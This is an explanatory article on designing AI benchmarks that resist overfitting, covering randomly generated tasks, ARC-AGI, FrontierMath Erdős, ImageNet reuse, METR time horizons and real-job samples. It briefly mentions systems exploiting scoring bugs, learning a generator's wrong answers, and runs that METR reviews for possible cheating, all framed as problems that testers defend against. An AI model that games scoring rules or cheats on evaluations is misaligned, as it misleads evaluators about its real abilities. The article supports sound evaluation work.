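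The tests furthest from the training tasks were two established maths benchmarks from outside the library. After training on generated maths tasks, the Qwen model and a small Llama model each gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. On MATH, which has harder competition problems, Llama gained 1.1 points and Qwen gained 9.7. If the scores before and after training are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain Llama's gain but not Qwen's. The MATH test included no worked examples to show the expected format, so formatting could again account for part of Qwen's gain.

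In these results, the benefit of training on generators varies greatly with the model and the test, so the gain on new draws from the generators can't be used to estimate the gain on other tests. The results don't, however, support the view that such training teaches only the generators' own tasks.

### Shortcuts and faulty scoring

A system can also do well by exploiting regularities that a generator puts into every draw. Nguyen and Trinh wrote 12 simple solvers that did things like return the input unchanged, swap one colour for another, crop the grid or copy an output from the examples. Together, these solved 15.7% of the puzzles from one of the researchers' earlier generators. New seeds would not have helped, because they would have produced about the same share of easy puzzles.

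For their later collection, Nguyen and Trinh rejected any puzzle that one of these solvers could solve. They also required the examples in each puzzle to rule out up to eight similar rules, to make it harder for a solver to find a wrong rule that fitted. But the generator introduced new regularities. Every input has a strip of ten cells at its edge that shows the role of each colour. A model that learns to read this strip can use it in every puzzle, whereas real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles present such information in different ways.

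Wrong answer keys can also reward training on the generator. In the earlier example, where 4% of the generator's answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 96%. A model trained on the generator might learn its mistakes and score 100%, ranking higher despite being less accurate. Such errors can be common. For example, BARC makes synthetic ARC puzzles by altering and combining seed generators based on the original puzzles, and Moffitt notes that nearly a third of these seeds turned out to produce incorrect results.

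Scoring rules need similar care. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency on each level by dividing the number of actions people need by the number the system takes, then squaring the result. If people need 20 actions and a system finds a bug that lets it finish in 2, its uncapped score would be 100 times the human standard. One such level could offset failures on many others, even if the environments were chosen at random. ARC Prize therefore caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it. It also limits the score for each environment according to the levels completed, so a system that finishes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40%.

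ARC Prize also checks whether luck is enough to win. It rejects levels that a random player would complete more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it is more lenient with the first level of an environment, which serves as a tutorial. In one public environment, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level. The first level counts for little in the final score, so the exception has little effect on it.

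### Defences against generator overfitting

Keeping the generator secret prevents developers from running it, but not from imitating it. The many synthetic ARC puzzles show how much a developer can do with public examples alone. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks. Secrecy protects a test much better when the tester publishes only a few examples and those examples don't reveal which task families the test contains.

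Most of ARC-AGI-3's environments are private and differ from the public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. Training on many imitations of the public environments can still prepare a model for the format, and ARC Prize calls this *domain-specific overfitting*.

Rotation means regularly replacing the test's task families. New seeds for old families don't count as rotation. Replacing only some of the families can make the average score misleading. If a tester replaces 20 of 100 families, a model that solves every task from the 80 old families but only 10% of those from the new ones will still score 82%. The tester should report the result on the new families separately. The new families also stop being useful once developers have had time to imitate them.

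Declaring training data helps readers interpret a score, though it doesn't stop anyone from preparing for the test. NVIDIA's *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* is a public set of 10,000 ARC-style puzzles for training language models. Its documentation lists the sources, including NVARC's puzzles, and states that NVIDIA excluded all 514 puzzles that appear in the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model can't memorise those puzzles from this dataset, but training on it would still prepare the model well for the format, so its ARC scores would be weaker evidence of general ability. Leaderboard readers would need to know which models trained on the puzzles, but the documentation doesn't name any.

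A tester can also check whether the families differ. The program-length check for ARC-AGI-3 flags a pair of environments only if a shared solution is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This works poorly when the environments differ in size. Suppose one environment needs a 400-line program, and part of that program can solve a second environment that needs only 100 lines. The shared program is 20% shorter than the combined 500 lines, so the pair passes, although the second environment requires nothing new.

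A better measure would be the share of the second solution that a programmer still has to write when given the first, which is zero in this example. Testers should also compare each environment with all the others together, because an environment could combine parts of several earlier ones without being very similar to any of them. Both checks depend on how well the programmers shorten their solutions, since nobody can be sure they have found the shortest program.

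Nguyen and Trinh compared what their rules did by running 89,600 candidate programs on a fixed set of inputs. They discarded programs that behaved like another, allowing for rotations and reflections. About 39% were duplicates, although no two programs had the same structure. Counting programs can therefore greatly overstate the number of task families. This method doesn't detect different rules that require much the same skill.

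A more basic limitation of both methods is that they compare a benchmark's tasks only with one another, while generator overfitting depends on how much the tasks resemble the developer's training data. If developers disclosed that data, or let a trusted auditor examine it, a tester could compare the tasks with it directly.

### When broad practice is real learning

One objection is that generator overfitting stops being a problem once training is broad enough. People also get better at solving problems by practising on many kinds. If a model has trained on tens of thousands of varied task families and can solve almost any task from that space, it seems odd to call its ability fake.

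Training on a benchmark's task families is harmless if it covers the tasks the score is meant to represent. Whiteson and colleagues made the same point about fitting an algorithm to its target distribution. But a benchmark of general intelligence is meant to represent tasks that nobody prepared for, so the model also has to do better on tasks outside the families it practised.

Researchers could test this by comparing two copies of the same model:

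1. They train one copy on the generator and the other for the same amount of time on varied material unrelated to the benchmark.
2. People who have not seen the generator write new task families in the same format, along with unfamiliar tasks in other formats. The original model should find these about as hard as the generator's tasks.
3. The researchers test both copies on new draws from the generator, on the new families and on the tasks in other formats.

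If the first copy leads only on new draws, it has overfitted to the generator. If it also leads on the new families but not in other formats, it has become better at that type of puzzle. A clear lead on all three would be good evidence that the training improved a broader ability. With 400 new families, one task from each and independent errors, the difference between the two copies would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 points. The test could therefore detect a lead of 10 points but probably not one of 3.

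The researchers should also repeat the experiment with different numbers of training families, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the objection is right, the lead on tasks outside the generator will grow as training becomes broader. If only the score on new draws keeps rising, the model is learning to cover more of the test but gaining little that it can use elsewhere.

The existing experiments had mixed results. Training on Nguyen and Trinh's generated puzzles produced a large gain on new puzzles from the same generator but no detectable gain on real ARC puzzles. Training on Reasoning Gym tasks improved performance in several other categories and, for one of two models, on an outside maths test. Neither experiment trained a second copy of the model for as long on unrelated material, so neither fully separates the effect of the generated tasks from the effect of additional training.

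## Where random sampling is unnecessary

Random sampling protects a test when developers or models could otherwise know its tasks in advance. A fixed or hand-picked test can be trustworthy without it under any one of four conditions:

- The test covers the whole job that the system will do.
- The answers did not exist when the developers built the system.
- An opponent creates new problems during the test.
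- Users need only a ranking of the systems, and the test is large.

Each condition supports a useful claim, but one much narrower than general intelligence.

### Tests of the whole job

The insurer Allstate ran a Kaggle contest to predict customers' purchases. A company in this position has no reason to object if contestants study its customers or spend months tuning a model for this one task, because it wants better predictions for new customers. The test must use cases that contestants have not seen, but the kind of task can be familiar.

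The contest attracted 24,532 entries. The public standings used 59,657 test cases, and the final ranking used another 139,199. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found that public scores overstated the top entries' accuracy, which was around 55%, by only about 1 percentage point.

Such a score is informative only while new cases resemble those in the test. In a contest on surface detection for robots, the public and private cases differed systematically. Of the 34 contests that Roelofs and colleagues examined in most detail, this one had the worst mismatch between public and private scores. An insurer could have the same problem if its customers changed.

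People can also claim much more than a good score supports. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare this to a children's story about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. They accept that benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are useful, but object when researchers treat them as measures of general "visual understanding".

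### Questions nobody could answer yet

A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. FrontierMath Erdős applies this principle with 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open. He picked only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

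With no answer key, the testers need another way to mark the work. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the procedure:

1. They state each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.
2. A model tries to prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works without human help or internet access, and has one attempt with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.
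3. A separate program checks that the proof concerns exactly the original statement, assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms and passes Lean's own checks.

In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The testers also made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and it solved five of the conjectures at least once. All the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom exclude the further attempts from the score. AI companies tend to announce their successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, whereas a fixed list and budget make the failures visible too.

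The official score is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of solving nothing. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra was ahead of the other models. It solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, while none of the other models solved either.

Requiring a Lean proof may also hide some of a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

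An unsolved problem can still have many published partial results, and the testers give each model an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts may take a long time to judge how much of a solution is new. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes an earlier case in which existing proofs may have influenced the model, although the mathematician Terence Tao considered the model's proof "rather different".

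A problem may also have a solution that the test's makers don't know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions in the literature that Bloom's website had not yet recorded.

An unsolved problem protects against gaming only until someone publishes a solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. For later models, the testers can remove every problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest. But this would also remove the problems that Astra solved in the official run, reducing its original score to zero. A fair comparison would require running the older models again on the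 remaining problems.

Hand-picked problems are also weak evidence of breadth. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum), and Bloom acknowledges that the list reflects his interests. Scores depend heavily on who picks the problems and how. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 7 of 10 research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. These problems came from several fields, and people rather than Lean marked the answers. Neither 70% nor 3% is an estimate of how often Astra can solve research problems in general.

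Forecasting tests apply the same principle outside mathematics. A tester asks for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, records the answers and waits. A common measure is the *Brier score*,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

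Developers of forecasting systems can practise on past events as much as they like, because this doesn't reveal future ones. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviews six contests in which contestants successfully tuned their systems on a held-back period of the same length as the one they had to forecast. But a test on past events can't be treated as unseen if the model's training data could include the outcomes.

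Even when the questions are about real future events, a system may score well with little insight. If 10% of the events in a test happen, a system that always answers 10% will get an average Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one that always answers 50% (lower is better). A system with web access can also copy the odds from a betting market. Testers should therefore compare a system with simple rules like these and with public forecasts. They also need questions about many unrelated events, since one election might settle fifty questions.

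### Opponents that adapt

Chess always starts from the same position, and anyone can study its rules and past games. A player can still face new problems in every game because the opponent chooses half the moves. If the opponent has three sensible moves at each turn, a system must prepare about 59,000 lines of play to cover the opponent's first ten moves and about 3.5 billion to cover twenty. Some lines lead to the same positions, which reduces the number, but a system that relies on memorised play will still soon reach positions it hasn't prepared for. A strong opponent can leave the familiar lines early and exploit weak replies.

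An opponent that learns from earlier games can find faults that random testing would probably miss. Suppose a system plays badly only in a type of position that arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. A tester who samples 1,000 games at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An opponent that knows the fault can try to create that type of position in every game.

Researchers trained a program to look for ways to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine used the resulting strategy to defeat KataGo repeatedly. Many strong opponents had lost to KataGo without exposing this weakness, so strength alone doesn't make an opponent a thorough tester. The opponent also needs time to study the system and the freedom to change its play.

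A fixed opponent offers much less protection, because a developer can find one winning sequence of moves and store it. The saved opponents in gg-bench, the set of games written by a language model, have this weakness if developers can practise against them. A weak opponent may never force a system to play moves it hasn't prepared.

Playing against even an excellent opponent tests a system's skill at only one game. Deep Blue's wins, for example, showed skill only at chess. To test whether a system can learn other games, evaluators would have to change the rules or choose another game, which brings back the problem of sampling from many games.

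### Large tests used only for ranking

Researchers reused the ImageNet test for years while developing new image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the reuse had inflated scores. They repeated the original process as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 new images. The table shows some results.

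| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models, but their order hardly changed. A straight line describes the relationship well:

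new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that was 10 points ahead on the original test was about 11 points ahead on the new one. Later models tended to lose slightly less than earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of adaptive overfitting had produced their high scores. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

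Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They chose images from the same pool in three ways, based on how many workers had agreed that an image belonged in its category. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original with one method and 2.1 points above it with another. All the images had correct labels, so a seemingly minor choice about which to include changed average accuracy by about 14 points. They can't rule out that reusing the test had also inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would make the scores misleading but leave the ranking intact.

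Kaggle contests allow a cleaner check, because the site usually divides each test at random into public and private parts. Both parts should be equally difficult, so a lower score on the private part suggests overfitting or chance. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top entries, the effect was usually less than 1 point of accuracy.

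Most of the exceptions either split public and private cases in an unusual way or had very small tests. One public test had only 90 cases, which gives a standard error of about 5 points at 50% accuracy. Another contest had about 4,000 cases, but they came from only seven people. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, which would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points if the cases were independent.

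*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the Kaggle study as evidence that rankings held. The study concluded that overfitting had not changed which entries were among the best, but it deliberately compared scores instead of ranks. When many entries have nearly equal scores, small random differences can move them many places. A large test can reliably separate clearly different systems, but it may not identify the best one when scores are close.

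### Why reuse did so little harm

Reusing a test did little damage, though in theory it should have done more. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that reuse appears to remove the statistical guarantees of a held-back test. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Researchers may have acted roughly like the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements, or the models they tried may have been too similar to one another to overfit to the test's quirks.

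The second explanation has a mathematical form. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal to measure how much information someone would need to identify the chosen model if they knew the field but had learned nothing from the test. If b bits are enough, there are at most 2^b candidates. For a test of n independent questions, standard probability bounds then imply that, with at least 95% probability, no candidate's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than

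√((b · ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n)).

With b = 100, this limit is 2.7 percentage points for a test of 50,000 questions but 60 points for a test of 100, so it doesn't give small tests of general intelligence the same protection.

Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's inventors, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he argues that benchmarks drove progress because rankings carried over to other data even though scores did not. The best method on ImageNet was usually better on other data too, so researchers could make progress by adopting it, even without a reliable estimate of its accuracy.

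Hardt's most striking evidence is ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt admits that people mostly noticed the success of benchmarks in hindsight, and that the field was largely lucky.

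### Whether rankings of language models are as reliable

The ImageNet and Kaggle findings apply only partly to language models trained on web data. They give some reason to doubt that ordinary reuse of a large test will ruin its ranking of models, but they don't address differences in how well models were prepared for the test. In the ImageNot experiment, every model design was trained on the same images. Language-model developers use different and mostly undisclosed data, so a higher score may come from more practice on similar tasks.

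In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) stress that training on the test task is not misconduct. It can still change a ranking. If a model with a true accuracy of 70% gains 8 points from this training, it will outscore a model with a true accuracy of 75% that gained nothing. The GSM1k results suggest that inflation can be this uneven.

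One remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same task data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that different benchmarks then rank the models much more consistently. This supports the view that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the method measures what a model can do after practice, not how it handles a task nobody prepared it for. Outsiders also can't apply it to models whose developers don't let them do the extra training.

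Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt argues that greater variety among the tasks makes rankings more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this one. A benchmark of general intelligence needs that variety, so its rankings can't be expected to be as stable as ImageNet's.

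## Where random sampling is impractical

For many of the abilities that people most want to measure, random sampling would help but nobody has a practical way to do it. A randomly sampled test needs:

- a task space that someone can describe precisely enough to draw from
- a cheap way to produce each task
- a reliable way to mark the answers
- some knowledge of how hard the tasks are
- enough time and money to run many tasks on every system

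A week-long engineering project meets almost none of these requirements, whereas maze puzzles meet all of them. A program can draw a maze, find the shortest route and adjust the difficulty, and each attempt uses few resources.

Even describing the task space can be difficult. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expanded its collection of software tasks from 170 to 228 without a rigid rule for which tasks to include. It concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. To sample randomly from "useful software tasks", someone must first decide which tasks count and how common each kind should be.

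### What new kinds of task cost

ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted every game to differ from all the others, so they couldn't rely on a generator. ARC Prize set up its own game studio, where each environment went through four stages:

1. A developer described the concept and the team reviewed it.
2. The developer built a prototype and colleagues tried it.
3. Members of the public tested it.
4. The studio marked it as finished and ready to go into one of the benchmark's sets.

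According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of new environments was often harder than programming them. Automation helped mainly with checking. Programs played up to a million random moves in an environment to find crashes and levels that a player could win by luck.

People who tested the games received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. Each environment needed ten testers, and at least two had to complete every level. The studio recorded 486 participants and 414 candidate environments, of which 135 ended up in the benchmark. If each participant attended one session, their pay totalled about $56,000 to $83,000, or roughly $410 to $610 for each environment in the benchmark. The developers' time probably cost much more. The games o1 wrote for gg-bench cost about $9 for each one that passed the filters, but they came from a much odder distribution.

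Evaluating one leading model on the full set can also cost tens of thousands of dollars. To limit this, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects scores, because the squared efficiency formula would give a system that needed more actions less than 4% for that level anyway. But if a run costs $20,000, testing ten older models on one new set of games would still cost $200,000.

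### Why human baselines don't carry over

ARC Prize sets a separate human standard for each level of ARC-AGI-3. It ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they took, and uses the person near the middle, such as the third of five, as the standard.

The standard can vary greatly even within one game. In the public environment vc33, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than 5. Suppose a tester guesses that people need 20 actions for a new level, but they need 40. A system that also takes 40 will score (20/40)² = 25% instead of 100%. To avoid such mistakes, the tester has to recruit people who have never seen the new game, and each of them can provide only one first attempt.

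A human baseline can be reused when the distribution of tasks stays the same. If people have attempted 200 random mazes from a generator, their average result is a fair standard for the next 200 mazes, though not for any particular maze. This doesn't work for a new task family, because the earlier results can't be used to predict how hard people will find it.

A baseline also depends on which people provide it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task AI systems can complete may differ by a large factor depending on the field and on the people used for comparison. Hernández-Orallo adds in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines, and that the human average is a misleading threshold for "human-level" performance. He would prefer a scale that doesn't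 depend on any population or, failing that, a comparison with the whole distribution of human results.

### Long projects, research and physical work

METR measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it is likely to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the task's length.

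Of the 228 tasks that METR used in January 2026, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just 5 of those, and the other 26 times were estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, since three successful attempts at a 40-hour project take 120 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts.

As a result, METR couldn't measure the best systems precisely. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

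A generator can't produce a long task by joining short ones together. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem. To produce such a task, a generator would have to create a large working system with faults that depend on one another in realistic ways.

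Each evaluation also takes a lot of work. METR runs every task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and people review any run in which the system may have cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

In November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This is only one kind of evaluation, judged by one organisation, but it suggests that testers can't yet have a model write research tasks for them.

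Research questions are also hard to mark. A proof checker can mark some mathematics, as in FrontierMath Erdős, but experts must judge most original research, and they may disagree. Testers are therefore tempted to choose only work that a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in real jobs. METR's own findings support him. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

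Physical tasks also take a long time to run. If a robot needs ten minutes to clear a table and someone needs five minutes to set it again, 1,000 attempts will take 250 hours. A simulator can generate any number of tables, but the score will then depend partly on how closely the simulated objects behave like real ones.

### Sampling from real jobs

A tester who can't generate realistic work can collect it from people who have already done it. A careful version would work like this:

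1. The tester chooses an inventory of jobs, such as O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.
2. The tester draws occupations at random, giving more weight to those with more hours worked or higher total wages.
3. Workers in each chosen occupation supply a randomly selected piece of recent work, with the instructions and files they received.
4. The tester records everything left out of the test and why.

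GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both from 2025, do something similar without random draws. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, and experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each, based on their own work.

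For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought completed projects from freelancers on Upwork and added some from elsewhere. They paid an average of $41 for each work sample, while the projects in the final set had cost an average of $633 to produce. Buying finished work is therefore a cheap way to get long tasks, and each task comes with an example of a successful human result.

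| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which experts graded 220 | 240, selected from about 550 |
| Coverage | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Median human time | 5 hours (graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| GPT-5's result | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Both results for GPT-5 come from comparing its work with professionals' work. The benchmarks used different software around the model and gave graders different instructions, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has more video, design and 3D modelling. Both use real, paid work, yet someone who saw only one benchmark would get a very different impression of what GPT-5 could do from someone who saw only the other.

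The filters also introduce biases. Both benchmarks leave out physical work and tasks that require talking to other people. GDPval also excludes tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, and its instructions supply the full context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut some of that context from the instructions. These choices probably make models look better than they would in the same jobs.

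The Remote Labor Index has at least one bias in the other direction. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI systems could already complete many of those projects. Excluding them was reasonable for a test meant to track future progress, but it lowers the score as an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

If the excluded tasks make up a share x of all the work and a system scores s on the rest, its true score lies between (1 − x)s and (1 − x)s + x. With 40% of the work excluded and a score of 50% on the rest, the true score could be from 30% to 70%. Adding more tasks of the kinds already included doesn't narrow this range.

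Grading also takes a lot of labour. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took only 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time. The agreement rate isn't very informative because nearly all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every success and a random sample of 50 comparisons, and found no acceptable AI work that evaluators had rejected. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

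Even a perfect sample of real jobs would only partly replace a test of general intelligence, because developers can read the inventory the jobs are drawn from and train their systems on every occupation in it.

### Comparing systems that took different tests

Replacing tasks protects a test from leaks but makes scores harder to compare. If one system takes a test in March and another takes a new one in June, their scores may differ partly because one test was harder. When both tests are random draws from the same generator, any difference in difficulty is due to chance and shrinks as the tests get larger. But replacement tasks written by people may be easier or harder overall than the originals, and adding more of them won't correct that.

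Giving every system the same fresh draw removes most of the problem. If each task result has variance v and there are n independent tasks, the difference between two systems' scores has a standard error of

√(2v/n) with separate draws, and √(2v(1 − ρ)/n) with the same draw,

where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same task. With v = 0.25, n = 100 and ρ = 0.6, sharing the tasks reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

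The tester has to rerun older systems whenever the tasks change. When METR enlarged its task collection, it reran only 14 of 33 models. Some were no longer available, and others needed major changes to the software around them or had never been close to the best.

The reruns showed how much changing the tasks can affect results. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose only from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old result with Opus 4.5's new one would give a ratio of 2.3. Some of these changes were random noise, and the values are out of date because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

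If rerunning every system is too expensive, the tester can keep some *anchor tasks* in both the old and new tests. Suppose each test has 100 tasks, including the same 40 anchors. System A takes the old test and solves 60% of the anchors and 60% of the other tasks. System B takes the new test and solves 70% of the anchors but only 50% of the others. A's total is 60% and B's is 58%, but B did better on the anchors, so the new tasks are probably harder than the ones they replaced.

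Forty anchors are too few to be sure of this. With the same variance and correlation as before, B's 10-point lead on them has a standard error of 7.1 points. The anchors are also the tasks most likely to have leaked, because they are old. If B had trained on them, testers would overestimate both its ability and the difficulty of the new tasks. Testers should therefore keep anchors secret and retire them after a few rounds.

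Statistical calibration estimates the difficulty of each task from the results of many systems. A common method is *item response theory*, which educational testers use for exams. In one version, the chance that a system solves a task is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. With a = 1, a system of ability 1 solves 73% of tasks with difficulty 0. A system of ability 2 solves only 50% of tasks with difficulty 2. The model correctly identifies the second system as better despite its lower score, provided that the estimates of difficulty are right.

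Fithian (2026) applied such methods to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI hardly changed as the time people needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A tester who set the difficulty of new tasks by human time alone would miss this difference.

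To calibrate the difficulty of new tasks, a tester needs some results on them. The tester can first run several reference systems, preferably open models on the tester's own computers so that the tasks don't reach a developer's servers. However, if every reference system fails a task, the tester learns that it is hard but not how hard. Calibration is easier when a generator produces the tasks, because the tester can work out how difficulty depends on settings such as maze size and then apply this to newly generated tasks.

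The formula also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability. This may work fairly well for similar tasks, but a varied test can include tasks that are easy for one system and hard for another, so no single difficulty value is right for both systems.

### Choosing a method

A tester can choose between the main options as follows:

1. Write down what the score should show. If it only has to rank clearly different systems, or measure performance on a known job, a large fixed public test may be enough.
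2. If the score concerns known task families, and a program can produce the tasks and mark the answers, generate the tasks at random. Choose the seed after the developers have finished their systems.
3. If the score concerns work that a program can't produce, check whether people regularly create suitable tasks, as they do in competitions and freelance projects. If so, collect a new set for each round of testing.
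4. If not, commission a hidden handwritten set and reserve money for replacing it when it leaks.

Suppose a delivery company wants to compare route-planning programs. It should use randomly generated tasks, because the job belongs to one known family and software can generate addresses, check that a route visits them all and calculate its length. The company can base the generator on last year's orders, draw 1,000 delivery days once the programs are final, and test every program on the same 1,000. Practice on the generator does no harm here, but the company should occasionally check the results against real deliveries.

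Suppose a research institute wants to know whether AI agents can carry out unfamiliar engineering projects that would take a person a week. No generator can produce these projects, but engineers complete them regularly, so the institute can buy unpublished ones and replace them periodically. With 60 projects, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Every agent should attempt the same 60 within a few weeks, and engineers should mark the results without knowing which agent produced them. The next year, the institute could replace 40 projects and keep the other 20 secret as anchors for comparing scores between years. It should publish its reasons for rejecting projects, because the score will apply only to work that engineers were free to sell and that an outsider could complete from written instructions.
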